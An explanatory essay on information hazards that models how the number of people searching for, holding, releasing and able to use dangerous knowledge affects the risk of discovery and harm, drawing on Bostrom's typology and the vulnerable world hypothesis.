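# Information hazards and the number of people searching for dangerous knowledge

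## What information hazards are and how they lead to harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, and sorts such hazards into types. Societies withheld some information for this reason long before the term existed. Courts keep some facts from jurors, drug trials don't tell patients whether they are taking the medicine or a placebo, and governments keep military secrets. These are narrow exceptions to a general preference for knowledge. Researchers worry most about findings in physics, biology or computing that a small group could use to hurt a very large number of people. The danger may depend on how many people look for such findings, how many know and discuss them, and how many could act on them. Researchers disagree even about whether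 larger numbers increase or reduce the danger.

The definition covers only true information. A false report that a carcinogenic medicine is safe can kill people, but the remedy is to correct the error, and Bostrom excludes such cases. He also excludes orders, since a dictator who proclaims an invasion does harm by speaking but hardly by informing anyone. He does not count justified harm either, such as when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, although that information is a hazard to the criminal.

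An information hazard is a risk, so harm need not follow. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published a guide to the concept, gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology. The paper can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. When people have no specific reason to expect harm and only want to keep the possibility in mind, the guide suggests the weaker phrase "potential information hazard", and it advises against applying the label to, for example, all biological research. It also corrects the common misuse of the term to mean only knowledge that hurts the person who has it, since in the cases with the highest stakes, most of the people harmed never knew the information.

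### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom first sorts information hazards by the form in which the information is transmitted. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The blueprint would save years of design work for a government that already wants the weapon and has the industry to build it. The owners of such details can control who sees them. Microsoft did roughly this with the sensitive data and software behind a biology study. It paid for IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, to store the material and share it under tiered access, and the journal *Science* accepted the arrangement. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, no leading scientific journal had, to the company's knowledge, formally endorsed such a scheme before.

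An idea hazard is a general idea that can lead to harm even without details. A well-prepared developer may need no more guidance than the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb. Knowing that somebody has succeeded is also valuable, because it shows everyone else that the effort can work. An idea may fit into a single sentence, which makes it much harder to keep secret than a file.

Governments sometimes disclose an idea but withhold the data behind it. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* recounts a Reuters report that three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced on 2 December 2026 that AI discoveries affected some of the cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, and they did not name the discoveries or the vulnerable methods. Professional codebreakers now know that there is something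 to find. The agencies presumably thought the warning was worth that risk, because the National Security Agency was also pressing for national security systems to move faster to encryption that resists quantum computers.

An attention hazard can exist even when every relevant fact is public. An adversary looking for the most effective way to do harm has countless options to search through. If a country's public debate about defence keeps returning to attacks with viruses, the adversary learns where to look first. Bostrom points out that the better defenders become at identifying their own greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately omits citations from one passage, on the ground that every link to a public hazard makes dangerous details a little easier to reach. Clumsy censorship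 can also draw attention to information. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considers a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

The rest of the typology consists of three more channels (template, signalling and evocation hazards) and a second classification by effect. Its groups cover adversaries, social organisation and markets, irrationality and error, valuable states and activities, information technology systems, and development. The last group is the most directly relevant to dangerous inventions. In a development hazard, progress in some field produces a capability that is prone to accident or abuse by a wide range of people, whereas in an enemy hazard, a particular foe grows stronger by learning something.

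Bostrom catalogues these harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge or trying to establish how common or serious they are. He says that anyone forming a considered view on policy would first have to address those questions. He thinks the best response is often to ignore the hazard, because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge and societies may do too little to acquire knowledge even when they take full account of the hazards. He sketches two possible policies without choosing between them. The first would have outsiders with less stake in a field than its own scholars help decide which areas of knowledge to promote, leave alone or impede. The second would have people remain committed to free inquiry while accepting that some truths do harm. He adds that perhaps the strongest reason for this commitment is itself an information hazard, because norms of truth-seeking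 are fragile and convenient exceptions could wreck them.

### From search to harm

A dangerous fact cannot cause harm until someone finds it. Harm usually follows a sequence of events: someone searches in an area, someone finds the fact, someone releases it or lets it leak, others learn it, someone acts on it, and defences fail to prevent the harm. A finder who wants to cause harm can act alone, without the fact spreading to others, but most people who make discoveries do not want to cause harm.

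In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines how a dangerous discovery could spread until it causes a catastrophe. The physicist Leo Szilard, who really did conceive of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers in this version that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. He wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the secret. Suppose he persuades the US government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Students and teachers shut out of their field speculate about the danger, and some work it out. A few tell colleagues to impress them. An opponent of the ban publishes the secret, careless or disgruntled laboratory staff reveal it, spies carry it abroad, and scientists in other countries discover it themselves. People then begin to destroy cities with the bombs.

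The story is fiction, and it assumes an easy way to make a nuclear bomb, which no one has found so far. A real bomb takes several kilograms of fissile material, which is very hard to produce, and only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote. The story clearly separates the points where secrecy can fail, but it gives no evidence of how often secrecy fails in practice.

Each step depends on a different group of people. Searchers are the people looking in an area, even if they are looking for something other than the dangerous fact. Their number affects whether and how soon anyone finds it. In 2001, for example, an Australian team that wanted to control the mouse population published a result with uncomfortable implications for smallpox vaccines. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, use the episode to illustrate how poorly existing security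 practices in biology suit hazardous information. They also make the general point that the people who produce such information may differ from those who misuse it.

Once the fact is found, everyone who knows it is a holder. Szilard's difficulty is that every time he tries to protect the secret by persuading someone, he creates another holder. Deciders are the people who can release the finding on their own, with or without the authority to do so. If there are several, the most optimistic one determines whether it is released. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes an imaginary research group in which nearly everyone thinks publication is too risky, but the one member who disagrees mentions the finding at a conference. Incentives in academic science also favor publication because, as Lewis and colleagues note,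 universities rarely grant tenure for papers that researchers chose not to publish.

Users are the people able to act on the finding, which takes means as well as knowledge. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Other findings require varying amounts of money, time, equipment and practical skill, which scientists rarely write down. A finding may also be only one of several that a user needs. Lewis and colleagues reason that the one hardest to discover is the most hazardous to release, because releasing it removes the largest obstacle for someone who already has the others.

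The number of people using a dangerous technique can jump while the number who understand it stays the same. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "technique propagation", a term that *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) adopts. A few specialists who know how to cheat a pay phone cause little trouble. If one of them writes a program that gives free calls to anyone who downloads it, the telephone company has a serious problem, even though most of the program's users could not explain how it works.

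Most people who could do great harm never would. Bostrom is concerned about people who have the power to destroy civilization and also belong to what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the small share of actors who would destroy it even if they suffered greatly themselves. If that share is fixed, the number of such people grows in proportion to the number who have the power, so a group of a hundred million would very probably include at least one, while a group of a thousand might not.

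Defences also depend on how many people hold the information. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no antitoxin yet. The decision kept the sequence from possible attackers, but, as Lewis and colleagues point out, it also severely restricted the number of research groups able to work on a remedy. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins. Limiting how many people hold information therefore reduces the number of both possible attackers and defenders, and which effect matters more varies with the case.

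An invented example shows how much these numbers can differ. Thirty university researchers work on the same problem in an open network and share their results with one another before publishing. Their field contains a dangerous fact that about two hundred organisations in the world have the equipment to exploit. A government becomes worried, closes the network and moves the work to a secret laboratory with a staff of three thousand. The laboratory divides the work so that only fifty people see the whole result, and only the director may release it.

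| | Open network | Secret laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers | 30 | 3,000 |
| Holders, before any release | 30 | 50 |
| Deciders | 30 | 1 |
| Users | 200, once anyone publishes | 1 (the government itself), while the secret holds |

Moving from the network to the laboratory multiplies the number of searchers by a hundred and cuts the number of deciders from thirty to one. The laboratory will probably find the dangerous fact sooner than the network would, but is less likely to publish it. Whether the world is safer depends on how those two changes compare and how far one trusts the government in the bottom row. Officially there is only one decider, but any of the fifty holders could break the law and release the finding, so the true number is between one and fifty, depending on how well guards and penalties work. If a rival government then opens its own laboratory, there is a second director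 whom the first cannot overrule. Advice to keep the number of people small therefore needs to specify whether it means searchers, holders or deciders.

Writers tend towards one of three views. The first is that danger grows with the number of people searching for knowledge and deciding whether to release it, since each of them might find or release something ruinous. The most severe version is the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. The second view is that open search by many people is safer, because those who find errors and build defences need the same knowledge as everyone else. The scientist Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that for most of his life he believed in pursuing science aggressively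 and restraining only plainly harmful applications, but that he has begun to doubt whether this should hold forever. The third view is that the searchers' ability matters more than their number. Its supporters can cite Nielsen's remark that dangerous new weapons are seldom found by chance and usually come from a search guided by better understanding.

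## How the chance of a discovery grows with the number of searchers

A simple model shows how much sooner a discovery comes when more people are searching. In the model, N people search an area. Each has the same small chance r per year of making one particular finding, and one person's luck has no effect on another's. A single searcher gets through a year without the finding with probability 1 − r. All N searchers get through t years without it with probability (1 − r) raised to the power Nt, which for small r is very close to exp(−rNt). The chance that at least one of them makes the finding is the remainder:

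P = 1 − exp(−rNt)

The product rN is the discovery rate, the chance per year that anyone makes the finding, and the average wait is 1/(rN) years.

Suppose r, the rate at which each searcher makes the discovery, is 1 in 100,000 a year. A thousand searchers have a combined rate of 1% a year, which gives an average wait of a hundred years and a 9.5% chance of a discovery within ten years. With ten thousand searchers, the average wait falls to ten years and the chance rises to 63%. The chance rises less than tenfold because it cannot pass 100%. Where a discovery is already likely, extra searchers mostly make it happen sooner, and over a long enough period even a small group will make it. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, since nobody has measured r for a dangerous finding.

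More searchers also make it more likely that several people reach the same finding independently, in which case it stays secret only if all of them keep quiet. Suppose the first finder stays silent and the others keep searching. The chance that two or more people make the finding within ten years is about 0.5% with a thousand searchers and 26% with ten thousand. This tenfold increase in searchers multiplies the chance of at least one finder by nearly seven, but the chance of at least two by more than fifty.

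The model does not account for differences in searchers' ability, or for the fact that searchers repeat one another's work and learn from one another's results. It also keeps r fixed while the field develops.

### Searchers who repeat one another

If two laboratories run the same experiment, the second adds little to the chance of a discovery. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and model it by making the output of new ideas depend on the number of researchers raised to a power, λ, that is less than one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that twice as many researchers may then produce less than twice as many ideas, because of duplication or some other source of diminishing returns. In the discovery model, the rate now grows as N to the power λ. The table shows what happens when the number of searchers rises from a thousand, with a discovery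 rate of 1% a year, to ten thousand.

| Power λ | Discovery rate with 10,000 searchers | Average wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | 10% a year | 10 years | 63% |
| 0.75 | 5.6% a year | 18 years | 43% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% a year | 32 years | 27% |

If the rate of discovery grows with the number of searchers raised to the power of 0.5, a field needs a hundred times as many searchers to make discoveries ten times as fast. Adding searchers still speeds up discovery, but much less than proportionally.

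Nobody knows the right power to apply to the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues use 1 for their main results and check them at 0.75. They note that economists have no agreed figure, and that one economist, Michael Kremer, considered a value above 1, reasoning that researchers help one another. They also expect the power to depend on how fast a field grows. If a government doubled the research in a field within a year, the newcomers would probably get in one another's way, while a field that grew gradually would have time to spread out. Their count of researchers already allows for some differences in ability, because it divides research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. A less able researcher, who presumably earns less, therefore adds less to the total.

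Data on firms give some idea of how far returns diminish. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed US firms from 1977 and measured how a firm's patents changed when it spent more on research. The elasticity was 0.26 at the start and 0.48 by 2016. If those figures held over a large range, ten times the spending would go with between 1.8 and 3 times the patents. Fort and colleagues do not claim that the spending caused the patents, and a single firm can run out of good projects while its industry still has plenty. The figures are therefore weak evidence about λ for a field, but they suggest it is below one.

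The way people organise a search also affects how much work they duplicate. Suppose the secret laboratory imagined earlier replaces an open network of thirty researchers with a staff of three thousand. With r at 1 in 100,000 and no duplication, the chance of making the dangerous finding within ten years rises from 0.3% to 26%. If duplication lowers the power to 0.5, the chance rises only to 3%. A director could keep the power close to 1 by giving each team a different problem, which independent researchers drawn to the same fashionable problem could not easily do. But researchers in an open field can see what others have published, which helps them avoid repeating it. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reports that when the US patent office began publishing applications after eighteen months, instead of waiting until it granted the patent, the number of later applications that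 overlapped with a pending one fell by 5 to 15%, so openness evidently prevented some duplication but not most of it.

Shared information can also increase overlap. Khovanskaya and Sonin (2007), in *Coordination, Duplication of Efforts, and the Role of Public Information in R&D*, analyse two researchers looking for a treasure somewhere along a line. Each can search exactly half of the line, and if both find the treasure they split it. With no clue to its position, they divide the line between them, so one of them always finds it. Now suppose someone announces the result of a coin toss, and the coin is more likely to land heads the further right the treasure lies. After heads, both researchers concentrate on the right-hand end and leave between two sevenths and a third of the line unsearched on the left. Because the treasure is sometimes in that unsearched part, a true and informative hint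 has reduced the chance of finding it.

This result is little reassurance about dangerous findings, because it depends on the two researchers together being able to search the whole line. If they could search only a hundredth of it, the same hint would raise their chance of success from 1% to almost 2%, since both could search near the right-hand end without searching the same places. People looking for something hard to find usually search very few of the possible places, so a public hint probably makes them more likely to find it.

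Each discovery is also a hint about where to search next. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) had groups of four people search a board of hexagons for treasures. About 5% of the hexagons held one, and the treasures lay in tight clusters of three, so a player who knew where one was had at least a 33% chance of finding the next. Everyone saw the others' successes but not their failures. In one version, only the finder could search the rest of a cluster, while in the other anyone could. Players searched more overall when they shared discoveries, contrary to the prediction from economic theory that exclusive rights would encourage more searching. Lampert and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to give too little weight to rare events, which makes a large but unlikely prize less motivating than theory predicts.

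Players in a laboratory game risk much less than scientists do, so the finding about motivation may not apply to research. But the game resembles research in two ways that the simple model leaves out. First, once somebody publishes a discovery, r rises for every related finding, including dangerous ones. Second, researchers seldom publish their failures, so many spend time on the same dead ends.

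### Whether findings become harder to make

Duplication affects people who search at the same time, but later searchers may also face a harder task because earlier ones have already made the easy discoveries. Bloom and colleagues found signs of this in every area they studied closely. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than eighteen times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the whole US economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed somewhat, so growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year.

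If r for dangerous findings fell at the same rate, it would halve roughly every fourteen years, and the number of searchers would have to double in that time to keep the discovery rate steady. That inference depends on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues count ideas in units of proportional growth, so raising output by 1% takes one idea whether output is small or large. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first. A dangerous finding is a single event, and its difficulty need not rise in step with the difficulty of raising output by another 1%.

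Fort and colleagues counted patents instead and reached the opposite conclusion about ideas. Across all US firms, patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. The Asterisk article *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* uses the example of seeds to explain how both sets of results could be correct. If researchers breed better seeds but farmers do not buy them, crop yields stay flat even though the research succeeded. The article attributes the gap to markets that have become worse at rewarding the most productive firms.

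For hazards, the patent measure is the more relevant of the two, because a dangerous finding does not need a market. It is still a poor guide, because patents cover only a subset of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and firms generally patent what they hope to sell. Neither side in this dispute has measured how the chance of one specific discovery changes over time. For many discoveries, that chance must rise steeply at some point, because the number of searchers matters only once the knowledge they need is available. No number of physicists could have worked out the nuclear chain reaction in 1900, but Szilard thought of it only a year after James Chadwick discovered the neutron.

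### How often people make the same discovery

When a discovery comes within reach, several people may make it at about the same time. If this happened with nearly every discovery, removing one searcher would hardly matter, because somebody else would soon succeed. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that had more than one independent inventor, and concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found at least six men who claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 cases of multiple discovery, and came to regard it as the usual pattern in science.

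Long lists of this kind prove that multiple discovery happens, but they don't show how common it is. Neither list was a sample of all discoveries, and a historian who looks for duplicates will find more of them among famous inventions, whose origins people have disputed and documented. Some entries may also group different inventions together. For example, five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, but they could have built quite different boats.

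In the discovery model, the average number of people who would independently make a discovery in a given period is m = rNt. The number of finders follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare and independent events, so the probability of exactly k finders is exp(−m) × m^k / k!. When m is 1, 37% of possible discoveries have no finder, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. A world could therefore produce hundreds of multiple discoveries and still miss more than a third of the discoveries within its reach. In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used Poisson models to argue that chance could account for the pattern of multiple discoveries, with little role for individual genius or the spirit of the age.

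Historians cannot see the discoveries that nobody made, and they rarely count the ones that only one person made, so they have to infer m from the multiples alone. The finders are also not independent. Clancy points out that the people best able to repeat a discovery are also likely to hear about it, and they then work on something else. And m surely varies from one discovery to the next. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) analysed more than 40 million journal articles and counted two papers as the same discovery if each independently displaced the same older paper in later citations. They found that breakthroughs tend to be multiple, as Merton believed, but that a few discoveries had far more finders than a Poisson model with a single average predicts, as one would expect if searchers crowd into some problems and neglect others.

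This test is looser than requiring two people to find the same fact, since two different results can replace the same predecessor. It may be better for studying hazards, because finding a different route to the same dangerous capability undermines secrecy as much as rediscovering the first route.

Researchers have recently tried to measure the rate from a more complete record. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used an archive where biologists deposit three-dimensional protein structures. The archive usually keeps a structure confidential for two to six months, until the paper comes out. If two teams deposit the same structure before either can see the other's, they must have worked it out separately. Hill and Stein identified 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. Their main count leaves out teams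 that learned of a rival's success before depositing anything, so the total amount of duplicated work was larger.

Clancy collects several other measurements. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said that this had happened with their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In evolutionary medicine, 197 (5.6%) of the 3,488 new technical terms that later caught on first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. This is probably an overcount, because one author may have written both papers. The rate is much lower for US patents. Between 1998 and 2014, officials decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications, or about 0.02%.

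These rates suggest that few other people are close to making a typical finding. Clancy calculates that if a researcher dropped an idea and the chance of somebody else publishing it stayed at 2 to 3% a year, there would be a 54 to 67% chance that nobody had published it after twenty years. He warns that the annual chance could rise as others fill in the surrounding knowledge or fall as the field moves on.

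Periods when scientists in rival countries stopped communicating support the idea that communities of able scientists can miss the same result for a long time. During the First World War, citations to research from the other side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research subjects became less similar each year. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he learned, around 1990, that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Having a similar number of searchers did not lead the two sides to the same findings.

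Discoveries that people expect to be important attract more searchers. The most popular group of similar proteins attracts almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Stein (2021), in work with Hill, found that structures that look more promising attract more competition, and that teams finish them faster and to a lower standard. Clancy supposes that an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, in which case the chance that nobody discovers it within twenty years falls to 12%. He concludes that the main ideas of science have a lot of redundancy and the details much less, and that the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance nobody sees in advance.

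Governments and ambitious scientists will race towards a hazard that is obviously powerful, so holding back one group may delay its discovery by only a few years. A hazard that nobody expects, such as the one the Australian researchers came across while trying to control mice, could remain unfound for decades if the people who would have stumbled on it worked on something else. The number of people working in related fields may matter a good deal for unexpected findings like this.

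Researchers seem to overestimate how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that a competitor would publish first while their own paper was under review. The average answer was 27%, but the rate calculated from archive data was 3%. Scientists who justify releasing a dangerous result by saying that someone else will publish it soon may be making the same mistake. However, the comparison covers only one secretive field with unusually clear problems, and it doesn't measure how many rivals are pursuing a particular hazard.

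### The race with a defence

A dangerous finding does less harm if a defence is already in place. Suppose the same N people could find either the hazard, at a rate of hN, or a defence against it, at a rate of dN. The chance that they find the hazard first is h/(h + d), because N multiplies both rates and cancels out. If the two are equally easy to find, the chance is 50% with a hundred searchers or with a million, although the first discovery comes sooner with more searchers. Adding searchers would make the hazard more likely to be found first only if it raised the hazard's rate by a larger proportion than the defence's.

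One explanation is that defences take time to deploy. Doctors have to test a vaccine and factories have to make it, and millions of people have to install a software update. Say that this takes D years, and that the hazard is usable at once. The defence is then in time only if somebody finds it first, which has probability d/(h + d), and nobody finds the hazard during the D years that follow, which has probability exp(−hND). The chance that the hazard arrives before the defence is ready is therefore:

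1 − (d/(h + d)) × exp(−hND)

The probability that the hazard arrives in time to do harm does rise with N. Suppose, again for illustration, that h equals d, the rate hN is 1% a year and deployment takes ten years. The probability is then 55%, and ten times as many searchers would raise it to 82%. If duplication lowers the exponent on N to 0.5 for both kinds of search, the same tenfold increase raises it only to 64%.

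Making the defence easier to find lowers the probability but does not remove the effect of delay. If searchers find the defence nine times as readily as the hazard, the probability starts at only 19%, but ten times as many searchers still raise it to 67%. N and D enter the formula only as a product, so a tenfold cut in deployment time exactly offsets a tenfold rise in the number of searchers. The effect of adding searchers therefore depends largely on whether they also speed up deployment. They could help with design and testing, but could do little to shorten the wait for a trial's results.

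Cutting the number of searchers also has a limited effect. The probability cannot fall below h/(h + d), however few searchers there are, and this limit is 50% when the two findings are equally easy to make. Lowering the probability further requires changing what people search for. One such policy is what Bostrom calls differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first.

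More searchers can instead reduce the danger when attackers take longer to prepare than defenders. People who want to use a dangerous finding may need years to obtain equipment and learn the practical skills, while defenders may be able to respond quickly. If attackers need ten years longer than defenders and the other numbers stay the same, the chance that the hazard becomes usable before the defence is ready is 45% with the original number of searchers and 18% with ten times as many. The chance falls because the larger group is likely to find the defence while the attackers are still preparing.

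Both versions assume that people can look for the defence before they know about the hazard. Sometimes they cannot, since nobody can develop an antitoxin for a toxin that nobody has described. In such cases the hazard is always discovered first, and the number of searchers affects how long the world goes without protection. If searchers have a 1% chance of finding the defence each year and need ten years to deploy it, the unprotected period lasts 110 years on average. With ten times as many searchers, it lasts an average of 20 years, though it also begins sooner.

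## The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns dangers that civilization, as currently governed, would probably not survive. According to LessWrong's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, an early version arguably appears in Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords about the atomic bombs that the United States had dropped on Japan that year. Bostrom later defined the idea precisely and asked what governments would have to change if it were true.

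### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and the rest are shades of gray, either moderately harmful or good and bad at once. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

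Bostrom's story of Szilard and the easy bomb illustrates what a black ball could be like. After secrecy has failed and people have begun to destroy cities, a government could try to remove the ingredients, but in the story these are glass, metal and a source of electric current, which modern societies use everywhere. In the milder outcome, people abandon their cities and live without electricity, while the authorities use informers, raids and executions to keep the banned materials out of private hands. In the harsher one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear bombs until nobody can build another. Survivors would pass on the knowledge, so the danger would return once people relearned how to make glass and generate current.

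When Szilard thought of the chain reaction, nobody knew how hard a nuclear bomb would be to make. Nielsen points out that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only around $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The bomb is hard to make because of other facts of physics, which people learned only by doing the research.

### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually reach a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it. Even well-run states fail to prevent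 some murders, and such failures would matter far more if a murderer could destroy a city. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, a very large number of actors have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

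Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people, and it is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15% or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

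Bostrom sets this threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic changes in government. He presumes that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

A vulnerability begins when somebody discovers the technology and ends when societies can afford to stop it from doing unacceptable damage. If no protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Even then, devastation is not certain, because governments could change the semi-anarchic condition enough to prevent it, which Bostrom calls stabilising the world.

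### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are Bostrom's example of a type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization depends on how much damage each can do. If one person can destroy one city, it takes hundreds of attackers, although they need not cooperate or even know of one another. Bostrom also imagines a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and he thinks most cities might survive that. If the same five people could instead produce something that killed billions, he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. Groups with such ambitions have existed, including the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

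In a type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do so, even if their motives are ordinary. During the Cold War, each superpower had submarines that the other could not reliably find, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike" world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Each side would fear that waiting meant destruction, and two states would be enough for a catastrophe. Counting states can also understate the number of people involved. In August 1991, the leaders of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

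In a type-2b vulnerability, many people each do a little damage that adds up to devastation, so nearly everyone matters. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. He also imagines an action that saves each person a small fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2% to tempt them, that would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between 1% and 2%.

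In a type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the first people to use it destroy civilization by accident, without ill will or bad incentives. Bostrom's example is a high-energy physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" until the planet is gone. Physicists have concluded that the chance of this is negligible, though their analysis could contain a mistake. Bostrom reserves the type for bad luck that well-coordinated people would also have suffered. The wartime fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere therefore fits only partly, because rivalry with Germany could have pushed scientists to accept a known risk. Since one attempt is enough to cause the catastrophe, extra searchers affect how soon somebody makes it, but the number of people who could use the technology afterwards is irrelevant.

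### Counting the people who would use a black ball

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of more than eight billion people, that is over 8,000. Most of them lack the means to do great harm, so the danger depends on how many people have such means. The table treats people who have the means as a random sample of humanity and takes the residual to be exactly one in a million.

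| People with the means | Average number in the residual | Chance of at least one | The same chance if the residual is half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

People with the means to cause destruction are not really a random sample of the population. Training and steady employment might screen out some dangerous people, but a determined person could also acquire the skills specifically to do harm.

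Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, adds time to the calculation. In this model, E actors are able to end civilization, and each has the same small chance P of doing so in any year, whether from hatred, folly or a mistake. The probability that civilization survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), which has the same form as the discovery model, with users in place of searchers. The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. If P is one in a million, the median is 700 years with a thousand such actors and seven years with a hundred thousand. If E grows by 1% a year, a median that would have been 600 years falls to about 190.

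Sotos assumes that the actors decide independently and that every attempt succeeds. He counts only those who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale, so E is about two for nuclear weapons (the leaders of the United States and Russia). Bostrom's example of the nuclear briefcases suggests that even this simple count is uncertain. P is even harder to estimate, because nobody has observed a case of what it measures. The model is therefore better for comparing the effects of different numbers of actors than for predicting how long civilization will last.

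Bostrom estimates that halving the residual, the number of dangerous people, would cut type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers death tolls per attacker of one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to kill 15% of humanity would then be about 1,200, 120, 12, two or one, respectively. Halving a residual of 8,000 to 4,000 would still leave more than enough attackers in all five cases.

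Halving a residual of 8,000 prevents devastation only if the number of attackers needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000. If that number could be anything from one to many thousands, and each doubling is equally likely to contain it, the risk falls by ln 2/ln 8,000, or about 8%. Bostrom does not publish a calculation, but the same formula gives 10% for a residual of 1,000 and 5% for a residual of a million, which matches his range.

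This reasoning assumes that everyone has the means. When only a hundred thousand people do, and one of them would be enough, halving the residual roughly halves the risk, as the table shows. Bostrom allows that a new technology might need specialised equipment for its first few years, when laboratories could reduce the danger by screening applicants more closely. Halving the number of people with the means has the same effect as halving the residual, because only the product of the two numbers matters. Efforts to limit either number are therefore most effective while few people have the means.

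Reducing the chance that each actor causes a catastrophe can delay one, even if the reduction comes late. If a hundred thousand actors each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, Sotos's model gives an 86% chance of one within twenty years. Halving the chance per actor lowers this to 63%, which would be a large benefit if a defence were due in the twentieth year. Over a thousand years without a defence, it would make almost no difference.

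### An urn with many hands

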